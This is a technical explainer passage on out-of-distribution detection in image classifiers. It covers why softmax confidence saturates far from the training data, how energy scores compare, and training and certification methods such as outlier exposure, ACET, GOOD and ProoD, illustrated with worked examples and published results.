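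Borji also reports a correlation of about −0.02 between networks' resistance to small changes and their resistance to large ones. This adds little because nearly every network failed on nearly every heavily altered image, so there was little variation to correlate. The comparison between the undefended network and the adversarially trained one is more informative. Reznik and colleagues mention a similar 2020 finding by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who made CIFAR-10 images on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. People often could not recognise what the images showed.

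### Evidence from other researchers

Borji is the preprint's only author, and no other group appears to have published a replication or reply since July 2026. He has released his code and the materials for the human test, so the experiment would not be difficult to repeat. Other work supports parts of the result without repeating the whole experiment.

Nie and colleagues had already found that ImageNet networks often keep a confident label on heavily altered photographs, although less reliably than in Borji's tests. Part of that difference comes from the search settings. Inception v3 kept the label on 87% and 92% of images under two variants of the search that carry over some of the direction of earlier steps. Strengthening this carry-over raised both figures to 99%. Nie and colleagues did not test detectors.

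The best evidence on the human side is a peer-reviewed study with larger samples, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until it produced nearly the same activity as a real photograph at a chosen layer of a network. They did this for ten image networks and asked two groups, of 22 and 21 people, to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. When the matched layer was near the end of the network, human accuracy fell almost to chance, while the networks recognised the images as accurately as the original photographs.

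Feather and colleagues made their images by matching a layer's activity, whereas Borji maximised the confidence in a label, and they did not test detectors. But if the last layers respond to these images almost as they do to a real photograph, the logits should be almost the same too, and so should softmax confidence and energy, which are computed only from the logits. The study therefore makes it more likely that the drop in Borji's pilot is real, but it does not give a better estimate of the drop's size on his images.

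Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For an ImageNet network, the estimate was more than 130,000 of 150,528. These figures suggest that confidently labelled noise is not confined to a few unusual patterns, though they do not give the share of all possible images that a network labels with confidence.

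## Why softmax confidence rises where a model has no data

Noise that a model labels confidently is easy to find partly because softmax computes probabilities only from the differences between the classes' logits. A high probability therefore only means that one class's logit is well above the rest. That logit may still be low compared with those for ordinary photographs.

### What softmax discards

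Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The dog photograph from earlier had logits of 5, 2 and 1 and a softmax confidence of 93.6%. Subtracting 100 from each logit gives −95, −98 and −99. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out when softmax divides by the sum, so the confidence is still 93.6%.

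With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the higher logit and the lower one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.881, a gap of 4 gives 0.982 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Larger gaps hardly raise the confidence, because it can't exceed 1. This flattening is called saturation, and it gives an image with a gap of 10 practically the same confidence as one with a gap of 50.

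*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-56 network had a confidence of 1.0 on one image and 0.998 on another. It classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second 27th. The energy scores, which unlike softmax depend on the overall level of the logits, imply that the largest logit was about 32 for the first image and 14 for the second. The example shows how much information softmax can remove, although two hand-picked images cannot show how common such cases are.

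Softmax comes closest to "none of these" when it gives every class the same probability, which is 10% each with ten classes. That requires all the logits to be equal, and ordinary training does nothing to make them equal on images unlike the training set.

### A proof that confidence tends to 1

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, softmax confidence approaches 1 as an input moves further from the data in almost any direction.

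The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number as it is, so for any given input each unit is either off or on. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, and each logit follows a linear formula:

logit of class k = v_k · x + a_k

Here x is the list of pixel values, v_k is a list of weights, one per pixel, and a_k is a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own formula. The regions are convex, meaning a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

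Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line away from the origin, the input in which every value is zero. The line cannot leave a region and come back later, because convexity would require the stretch in between to lie in the region as well. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

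gap = α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

The second part is constant and the first grows in proportion to α. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, one logit exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the probability of its class tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate this unless its output were constant.

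A toy classifier with one input shows the effect. Suppose that it separates cats from small dogs by weight w in kilograms and that its training animals weighed between 3 and 9 kg. Its logits are

dog = max(0, w − 5)  and  cat = max(0, 7 − w)

This creates three regions: below 5 kg, from 5 to 7 kg and above 7 kg.

| Weight | Dog logit | Cat logit | Gap | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
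| 6 kg | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 kg | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 9 kg | 4 | 0 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 15 kg | 10 | 0 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 500 kg | 495 | 0 | 495 | practically 100% |

The classifier assigns a higher probability of being a dog to a 500 kg animal, which is probably a horse, than to any dog in the training set. It uses a single formula for every animal above 7 kg, and it learned that formula from animals of 7 to 9 kg.

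Temperature scaling does not prevent this. Dividing the logits by a fixed T also divides the gap between them by T, but the gap still grows without limit. With T = 100, the model's confidence on the horse is 99.3%, while its confidence on a 10 kg dog falls from 99.3% to 51%. The horse still ranks above every dog in the training set, so any confidence threshold that flagged the horse would also flag all of those dogs.

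Hein and colleagues add that a reject option, such as an extra class for "neither", would not solve the problem either. The extra class adds one more logit, and the model picks that class far out in a given direction only if its logit grows fastest there. There are no training examples that far out to ensure that it does.

### Which networks the proof covers

Softmax alone does not cause this rise in confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial-basis networks, which compute each logit from the input's distances to the training examples x_1, x_2 and so on:

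logit of class k = sum over examples i of c_ki · exp(−γ · distance(x, x_i)²)

Each term is a bump centred on one training example, with a height c_ki and a width that depends on γ. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. A toy classifier of this kind would give the horse a confidence of about 50%.

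Hein and colleagues also calculated how far an input must be from the training data for all classes to have nearly equal probabilities. With ten classes, if the bump heights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the squared distance to the nearest training example exceeds about 7/γ. They left finding neural networks with the same property as an open problem.

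The theorem covers networks that use ReLU or its variant leaky ReLU, with the usual convolutions, pooling and skip connections. Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the proof does not automatically extend to them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged in both directions, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other. This is one measurement, not a proof, but the digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% in 2016 also used GELU.

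### What happens within the range of real images

There is a limit to how far an image can be from the data, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, every possible image lies inside a box, and the theorem does not establish how high the confidence gets before the line leaves the box. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, so their case for images relies on measurements.

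Researchers multiplied random noise by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). They then set every value above 1 to 1, so that the results were valid images again. The networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of these images. At the CIFAR-10 network's median factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values end up at full brightness, so that network was nearly certain about images that were mostly white.

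The next table gives average softmax confidence without scaling. The smoothed noise is random or shuffled pixels, blurred and then stretched to full contrast. The optimised noise is smoothed noise in which a search changed each value by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence.

| Network trained on | Its own test images | Images from another collection | Smoothed noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
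| MNIST | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (SVHN) | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (SVHN) | 61.4% | 100% |

A network that recognised nothing in the noise should have a confidence of 10% on a dataset with ten classes, or 1% on CIFAR-100. The optimised noise is in effect fooling images, and Hein and colleagues saw no structure in it that resembled the training images. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.035, so the network was almost always more confident on the noise than on a real photograph.

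### Why softmax confidence often works anyway

A detector works as long as familiar images score higher than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this pattern in most of their tests when they introduced softmax confidence as a detector in 2016. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, but the AUROC was still 0.95. On unblurred random noise, it averaged 77% confidence, with an AUROC of 0.97.

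The same score also helped to find ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, but confidence still separated them from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93.

A plausible reason is that training widens the logit gap on the training images and, as a side effect, on similar images. Training doesn't directly widen the gap on photographs of other things, so it is usually smaller there, but nothing keeps it small. The detector does worse when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. On printed letters, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 92% and an AUROC of only 0.85. In a text test, a program that had learned grammar from newspaper articles could hardly distinguish weblogs from them (AUROC 0.61).

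Blurring the noise may also matter. Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUROC was 0.97 for plain noise, while Hein and colleagues' was 0.83 for smoothed noise, although the networks also differed. Both used random noise. The usual tendency towards smaller gaps does not protect against someone who searches for images with a wide gap, as Borji did.

### Other uncertainty measures

Softmax confidence is only one way to measure uncertainty, and Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, examined whether others avoid the problem. They had medical data in mind, where one measurement may drift far outside the range seen in training, so they let a single input value grow instead of the whole input. They considered four measures:

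- softmax confidence;
- predictive entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely;
- class variance, the disagreement among several networks about each class probability;
- mutual information, which is meant to isolate the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right network settings.

The last two measures require several networks, or several random variations of one network. Ulmer and Cinà proved that all four measures settle at a fixed value as the input value grows. A patient with an impossible blood pressure and one with a pressure ten times higher would get almost the same score. The proof assumes that every input value affects every logit in the final region. About 6% of the points in their plotted two-dimensional example violated this assumption.

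A measure that settles at a fixed value far from the training data may still indicate uncertainty. If several networks become certain of different classes, their average prediction remains uncertain, and a detector could use that. Ulmer and Cinà saw signs of this in an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse, where the areas of constant certainty were less apparent. Their result shows that these measures are unreliable because they stop responding to distance, but it doesn't show that they always miss a far-away input.

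Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that averaging a network's predictions over possible weights can keep its confidence below 1, however far an input is from the training data. They used a bell-shaped distribution of weights in place of fixed ones. Far from the data, the confidence then approaches a limit that depends on how widely the weights vary. Using a distribution for the last layer's weights alone was enough to keep the confidence below 1.

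Using the whole list of class probabilities instead of only the largest does not restore the missing information. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) proposes measuring how far this list lies from the average list for correct predictions of the same class, and reports good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But an input with a very wide logit gap has a probability of almost 1 for one class and almost 0 for the rest, just like a typical correct prediction, so it would appear familiar.

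### Training for low confidence

If training leaves the logits uncontrolled outside the data, one remedy is to include outside images in the training. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outlier exposure. They take a trained classifier and continue training it on two sets of images at once, with the loss

loss = −ln(probability of the correct class) + 0.5 × average over all classes of −ln(probability of the class)

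The first term applies to ordinary images, and the second to a large collection of other photographs. The second term is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took the other photographs from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing the CIFAR pictures. They then tested the trained model on kinds of images it had not seen in training.

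The AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. At the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images, the false-alarm rate for CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For noise with only two extreme values, it fell from 47.6% to 0.5%, even though the outside images were photographs.

The choice of outside images matters a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of ordinary images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar result when they retrained networks on fooling images. CIFAR-10 photographs hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier either, apparently because ten classes offer too little variety.

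Hein and colleagues tried a similar method with smoothed noise as the outside images. They also developed a stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Before each training step, ACET searches near every noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident. The step then trains the network to be less confident on that variant. The table shows average confidence for three CIFAR-10 networks.

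| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Optimised noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Training on noise alone fixed the model's overconfidence on random noise but barely changed it on optimised noise. ACET fixed both without reducing accuracy. Neither method changed the confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like CIFAR-10 than noise does.

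ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them too. With ACET, Hein and colleagues had to multiply noise by a median factor of 45.3, up from 8.1, to reach 99.9% confidence for CIFAR-10, but the factor did not change for CIFAR-100. On SVHN, half of the scaled images still received more than 95% confidence after clipping.

### Guaranteed upper limits on confidence

A search that finds no high-confidence image does not prove that none exists. Training for low confidence can make the confidence almost constant around an outside image, which leaves a gradient-based search with no direction to follow. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) therefore started their searches from several points, including a lower-contrast version of each image, and added a search that needs no gradients.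 These searches found high-confidence images for ACET networks they had trained with photographs as the outside images.

A certificate gives an upper limit on confidence without relying on searches. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) replaces each pixel value with a range, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and calculates layer by layer the range of values each unit could take. The final ranges give this limit for every image within the starting ranges. The paper's method, GOOD, trains the network to lower the limit on out-of-distribution images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 network trained with GOOD was guaranteed to have at most 22.7% confidence after any change of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

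Such ranges widen from layer to layer, which restricts GOOD to fairly shallow networks. Meinke and colleagues get round this by adding a small second network that only estimates the probability q that an input is in-distribution. With K classes, the combined classifier, ProoD, computes

probability of a class = q × (softmax probability of the class) + (1 − q) / K

This adds the "none of these" option that softmax lacks. If q is certified to be at most 0.2, the confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, whatever the main classifier outputs. Only the small second network needs a certificate, so the main one can be as deep as necessary.

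Meinke and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using SVHN images as the OOD inputs. The last two columns give the AUROC when an attacker can change each value in an SVHN image by up to 0.01.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC after their attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | none |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | none |
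| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | none |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

Outlier exposure improves detection of unaltered images but does not help against barely visible changes. ACET's AUROC under attack was much higher in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests a year earlier, at 0.880 on the same kind of images. The later tests used a stronger attack, but the networks and outside images also differed, so the attack may not explain the whole drop. ProoD loses almost no accuracy, but its guarantee is only slightly better than chance. On smoothed noise, its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.388 under attack, whereas GOOD still guaranteed 0.729. No method in the comparison could guarantee a useful detection rate at a fixed threshold.

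ProoD removes the problem that Hein and colleagues proved. The second network's last layer has only negative weights. As an input moves far from the training data, the values feeding into that layer grow, so q falls to zero and every class ends up with a probability of 1/K. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, achieved this earlier by adding models of how densely the data fill each part of the input space. The argument about lines and regions can also help a detector. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, uses it to show that a density fitted to a network's features vanishes far from the training data.

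The certificates cover only small changes to images that are already out-of-distribution. They allow each value to change by at most 0.01, whereas Borji's largest alterations would average about 0.29 per value if spread evenly. His images also start from ordinary photographs. Meinke and colleagues chose not to give guarantees for altered versions of such in-distribution images, because making a classifier robust to them is known to reduce its accuracy on unaltered ones. They note that some alterations may make a familiar image so untypical that it should count as out-of-distribution, but their method does not determine which alterations do so.

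## What the energy score adds and what it still cannot see

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu and colleagues proposed replacing softmax confidence with energy because two images can both have a confidence near 1 even when their largest logits differ a lot.

### From logits to energy

The energy of an image is

energy = −ln(sum over all classes of exp(logit))

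Softmax confidence is exp(largest logit) divided by the same sum. Taking logarithms gives an identity that links the two scores:

ln(softmax confidence) = energy + largest logit

The dog photograph with logits of 5, 2 and 1 has an energy of −5.066. Adding the largest logit gives −0.066, which is the logarithm of 0.936, its softmax confidence score.

Suppose a classifier gives one image logits of 10, 0 and 0 and another logits of 20, 10 and 10. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images have a softmax confidence of 99.99%. The energy score differs between them, at almost exactly −10 for the first and −20 for the second.

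When confidence is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit. Even if all the logits are equal, the energy differs from minus the largest logit only by the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Energy therefore mostly measures how large the largest logit is. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) found almost the same average AUROC for energy (0.806) as for the largest logit alone (0.810).

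### How much energy improves detection

Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on the photograph and 0.99 on the house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They then tested the same kind of network on six collections of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, mostly photographs of scenes.

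| OOD images | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

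FPR95 fell for every collection, but AUROC got worse for textures and house numbers. AUROC covers all thresholds, so energy must accept more of these images than softmax confidence does at some thresholds. This suggests that some of these images have very low energy. The gain was also smaller for a CIFAR-100 network, where average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so that detector still accepts almost three out of four OOD images.

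### Only high energy raises an alarm

The detector flags an image if its energy is above a threshold and accepts everything below it, however low the energy is. This works on the unfamiliar images usually used for testing because their logits tend to be small. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that, in a CIFAR-10 network, the features of house numbers lie closer to zero than those of CIFAR-10 photographs. The last layer multiplies features by weights, so features close to zero give small logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds a matching pattern in CLIP, where familiar images have a larger top logit and lower values for the other classes.

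An image that someone optimises towards a label can have the opposite property. To see when, suppose that each logit could move freely and that a search takes a small step to reduce the loss for label y. The logit of y then rises in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of y, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability. The resulting change in energy is proportional to

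(sum of the squared probabilities of all classes) − p_y

If y already has the highest probability, each squared probability is at most p_y times that probability, so the squares add up to at most p_y and the energy cannot rise. The dog photograph has probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, whose squares add up to 0.879. A step towards "dog" gives 0.879 − 0.936 = −0.057, so the energy falls slightly. A step towards "truck" gives 0.879 − 0.017 = +0.862. The energy rises sharply because the step mainly lowers the dog logit.

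A real search changes pixels, which moves all the logits at once, so the formula is only a guide. But it agrees with measurements by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), who made small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 photographs in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. Attacks that increased the loss for the correct label usually lowered the energy, while a standard attack towards a chosen wrong label raised it. Another common attack, which works on the gap between logits, produced energies that overlapped completely with those of unaltered photographs.

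Whether optimising an image towards a label lowers its energy therefore depends on the starting image and on the quantity that the search optimises. Before Borji alters his photographs, each one's own label already has the highest score. The formula predicts that energy will fall in this case, and his energy detector flagged none of the altered photographs.

If these images have unusually low energy, a detector could look for that instead. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, did this for ordinary adversarial examples by reversing the rule and flagging images whose energy was below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught 98.4% of the images from one attack, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, and 85.5% of the images from a second attack.

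Beadini and Masi then showed how to evade their own detector by adding a term to the attack that rewards higher energy. The energies of the attacked images largely overlapped with those of ordinary photographs, and the network's accuracy still fell to 0%.

None of these studies tests a two-sided detector, which would flag both unusually high and unusually low energy. It could keep the false-alarm rate at 5% by flagging the 2.5% of ordinary images at each end, but would then miss some high-energy images that the one-sided detector catches. It might catch altered photographs like Borji's, but knowing that the one-sided detector caught none of them does not tell us how far their energies fall below the normal range. Someone who knew about the detector could also aim for a normal energy, as Beadini and Masi did.

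Researchers have tried a two-sided test in another kind of model, the normalising flow, with little success. This generative model converts each image into a list of d numbers, which should look like independent draws from a bell curve. The length of such a list, the square root of the sum of its squares, is usually close to √d, so the test flags lists that are much shorter or longer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) reports that the researchers who proposed the test concluded it was not effective. The test can miss a list with one large value and zeros everywhere else, because the length of that list can be exactly √d. A two-sided energy test would also reduce each image to a single number.

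The usual rule that OOD inputs have higher energy does not always hold either. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to every layer of a CIFAR-10 network. In some of the layers that best separated in-distribution from OOD images, the OOD images had lower energy. They chose the better direction for each layer after seeing the results, which nobody can do for OOD images that have not yet appeared.

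### What training does to the level of the logits

Liu and colleagues describe energy as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input", so low energy should indicate a kind of image common in the training data. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats this claim, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues offer a proof of a similar one.

Adding the same number to all of an image's logits lowers its energy by that number but does not change its softmax confidence or its cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The number can differ from image to image, so two networks can have the same labels, probabilities and loss on every image and still rank the images by energy in completely different orders.

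Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, call this freedom an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". They use it to define a density:

density of an image = exp(−energy) / Z

An image's density is defined as exp(−energy) / Z, where Z is the total of exp(−energy) over all possible images, so that the densities add up to 1. Low energy therefore always means high density, whatever the network has learned. The same formula would turn almost any score into a density, so a high density need not mean that such images are common in the training data. Akhavan Attar and colleagues' proof also concerns the density that the model implies.

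Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of the training images. The formula for a small step shows that this is usually true once the network classifies an image correctly. But the changes to the logits add up to zero. For the dog photograph, they are +0.064 for dog, −0.047 for cat and −0.017 for truck. The loss widens the gaps between the correct class's logit and the others without directly moving the average logit, and it contains no term for images outside the training set.

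Making the density match the data requires additional training. JEM (Grathwohl et al.) adds a term for the density to the cross-entropy loss. A search starts from noise and repeatedly changes the image to lower its energy, with some randomness at each step. Training raises the energy of the images the search finds and lowers the energy of real photographs. The search resembles one for fooling images, except that the network is trained on the results.

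In the AUROC figures that Liu and colleagues compare for CIFAR-10 networks, JEM does worse than an ordinary classifier at detecting unfamiliar images. If energy detected these images because it tracks density, JEM should do better.

| OOD images | Energy of an ordinary classifier | Density from JEM |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| CelebA faces | 0.78 | 0.75 |

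The comparison suggests that energy works on these images mainly because their top logit is smaller, rather than because energy estimates how common the images are. The networks were not identical, though, so part of the difference may have other causes.

Even a model trained specifically to estimate density can fail to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Grathwohl and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.05 for Glow, a normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10, when the OOD images were house numbers. Glow gave almost every house number a higher density than it gave a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

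### Energy far from the training data

The proof by Hein and colleagues that softmax confidence approaches 1 far from the data has a close counterpart for energy. In the last region that a line away from the origin enters, every logit grows or shrinks at a constant rate, its slope. The largest slope determines the energy:

- if it is positive, the energy falls without limit;
- if it is zero, the energy settles at a fixed value;
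- if it is negative, the energy rises without limit.

Suppose a second version of the toy classifier for cats and small dogs subtracts 2 × max(0, w − 9) from both logits, where w is the weight in kilograms. This doesn't change the logits for the training animals, which weigh at most 9 kg, and it leaves the probabilities the same at every weight.

| Weight | Energy, original version | Energy, second version |
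|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | −1.69 | −1.69 |
| 7 kg | −2.13 | −2.13 |
| 9 kg | −4.02 | −4.02 |
| 15 kg | −10.00 | +2.00 |
| 500 kg | −495 | +487 |

In the original version, the 500 kg horse appears far more familiar than any training animal, and the energy detector would first flag animals of about 6 kg, which are in the middle of the training range. In the second version, the detector would flag the horse immediately. The training data gives no reason to prefer either version, because both have the same loss and the same energies on all the training animals.

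In practice, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights. The updates from the loss to the last-layer weights cancel out across classes, so they don't change the average of those weights over the classes. Weight decay shrinks this average towards zero, so the average logit should stay close to the same value for every input.

This makes the level less arbitrary, but it does not help with distant inputs. If the average logit is constant, the slopes of the logits average zero, so the largest slope is positive unless all the slopes are equal. The energy then falls without limit in almost every direction, as it does for the horse. The density formula also fails, because Z is infinite when inputs can be arbitrarily far away. Pixel limits keep Z finite for images, but they do not determine how low the energy gets before an image reaches them.

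One of Liu and colleagues' results fits this account. When they divided the logits by a temperature before computing energy, higher temperatures made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. At a very high temperature, energy depends almost entirely on the average logit, which carries little information if it is nearly the same for all images. If the average is nearly constant, energy adds information about how far the top logit is above the rest, a gap that barely affects softmax confidence once confidence is close to 1.

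### Different images with the same logits

The scores discussed so far that use only the logits lose information about the image. Two images with identical logits have the same softmax confidence, energy, entropy and largest logit, so neither a two-sided threshold nor a combination of these scores can separate them. If one image is a clear photograph of a dog and the other is coloured static, a detector that uses only the logits must accept both or flag both.

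Such pairs are possible because a classifier reduces many values to a few. A CIFAR-10 network turns 3,072 colour values into ten logits. Within one region of a ReLU network, every logit is a linear function of the image, so small changes to the image in at least 3,062 independent directions leave all ten logits unchanged. This count does not show that any of the resulting images are unrecognisable. The experiments by Feather and colleagues are better evidence, because people could hardly recognise images that produced nearly the same activity as real photographs in a network's late layers.

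The features just before the last layer still contain some of the lost information, and Yang and colleagues' detector, CORE, uses part of it. A class's logit is the sum of the features, each multiplied by that class's weight for it. CORE splits the features into a part parallel to the predicted class's weights and a remainder at right angles to them. Only the first part affects the predicted class's logit.

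For example, a network might predict "dog" for an image with three features, 5, 2 and 4. If the dog weights are 1, 0 and 0, the dog logit is 5 and the remainder is 0, 2 and 4. Changing the 2 and the 4 to any other values would not change the dog logit.

Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the remainder as everything that the classifier discards. If the cat weights are 0, 1 and 0, the second feature sets the cat logit, so changing that feature also changes the energy and the softmax confidence. With only these two classes, the third feature is the only one that affects no logit.

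For each class, CORE averages the direction of the remainder over training images. It then measures how closely the direction of a new image's remainder matches the average for its predicted class. Remainders from real dog images should point in similar directions, while the remainder from an OOD image that the network labels "dog" may point elsewhere. CORE puts this measure and the energy on a common scale and adds them.

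Across five combinations of network and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.806 for energy, 0.813 for the direction of the remainder and 0.849 for the two together. The remainder did better than energy in all three ImageNet tests and worse in both CIFAR-100 tests. These results show that the features contain useful information that energy misses. But the tests used existing collections of photographs, textures and digits, and included no images optimised to keep a label. A search could try to match the remainder as well as the logits, but Yang and colleagues did not test such a search.

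### Training the network to separate energies

Cross-entropy leaves the level of the logits free, but an additional loss term can control it. Liu and colleagues used outside images in the same way as outlier exposure, but added this penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual loss:

penalty = average over ordinary images of max(0, energy − m_in)² + average over outside images of max(0, m_out − energy)²

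The limits m_in and m_out are fixed numbers. If they are −23 and −5, an ordinary photograph with an energy of −20 adds 3² = 9 to its average, and an outside image with an energy of −7 adds 2² = 4. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the first energy and raising the second. Shifting all the logits of an image now changes the loss, so their overall level is no longer arbitrary on these images.

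The energy penalty reduced average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3% with the same small web images that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. Outlier exposure reached 8.5% with the same images and training settings. With the energy penalty, FPR95 was 5.3% on textures and 1.0% on house numbers, and classification accuracy hardly changed.

The CIFAR-100 result was much weaker. Average FPR95 fell from 73.6% to 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for outlier exposure. So a large and varied outside collection does not guarantee good detection, even when the test images are ordinary photographs and textures.

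Liu and colleagues used only one outside collection, so their experiments do not show how much the gain depends on that choice. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that outlier exposure depends strongly on the collection used. The energy penalty uses the same kind of examples, so it probably has a similar weakness.

Unlabelled collections can also contain objects from the classifier's own classes, and a network that trains on these as outside images learns to treat familiar objects as unfamiliar. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts unlabelled images into three groups with two energy thresholds, so that training uses only those that are reliably familiar or unfamiliar. The sorting relies on the network's own energies, so it could place an unrecognisable image with very low energy among the familiar ones.

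The penalty also sets no lower limit on energy. With m_in at −23, an ordinary photograph with an energy of −40 or even −400 adds nothing to the penalty. Fine-tuning trains the network to give high energy to images like those in the outside collection, but not to treat extremely low energy as suspicious. Liu and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned network on fooling images or on photographs altered beyond recognition.

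## How expected calibration error is computed and what averaging hides

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over a whole set of images, so it can hide a few confident mistakes. The formula shows how many it can hide and under what conditions.

### The formula and a small example

In its exact form, ECE compares each confidence with the accuracy of all the predictions that share it:

ECE = average over predictions of |accuracy at that confidence − that confidence|

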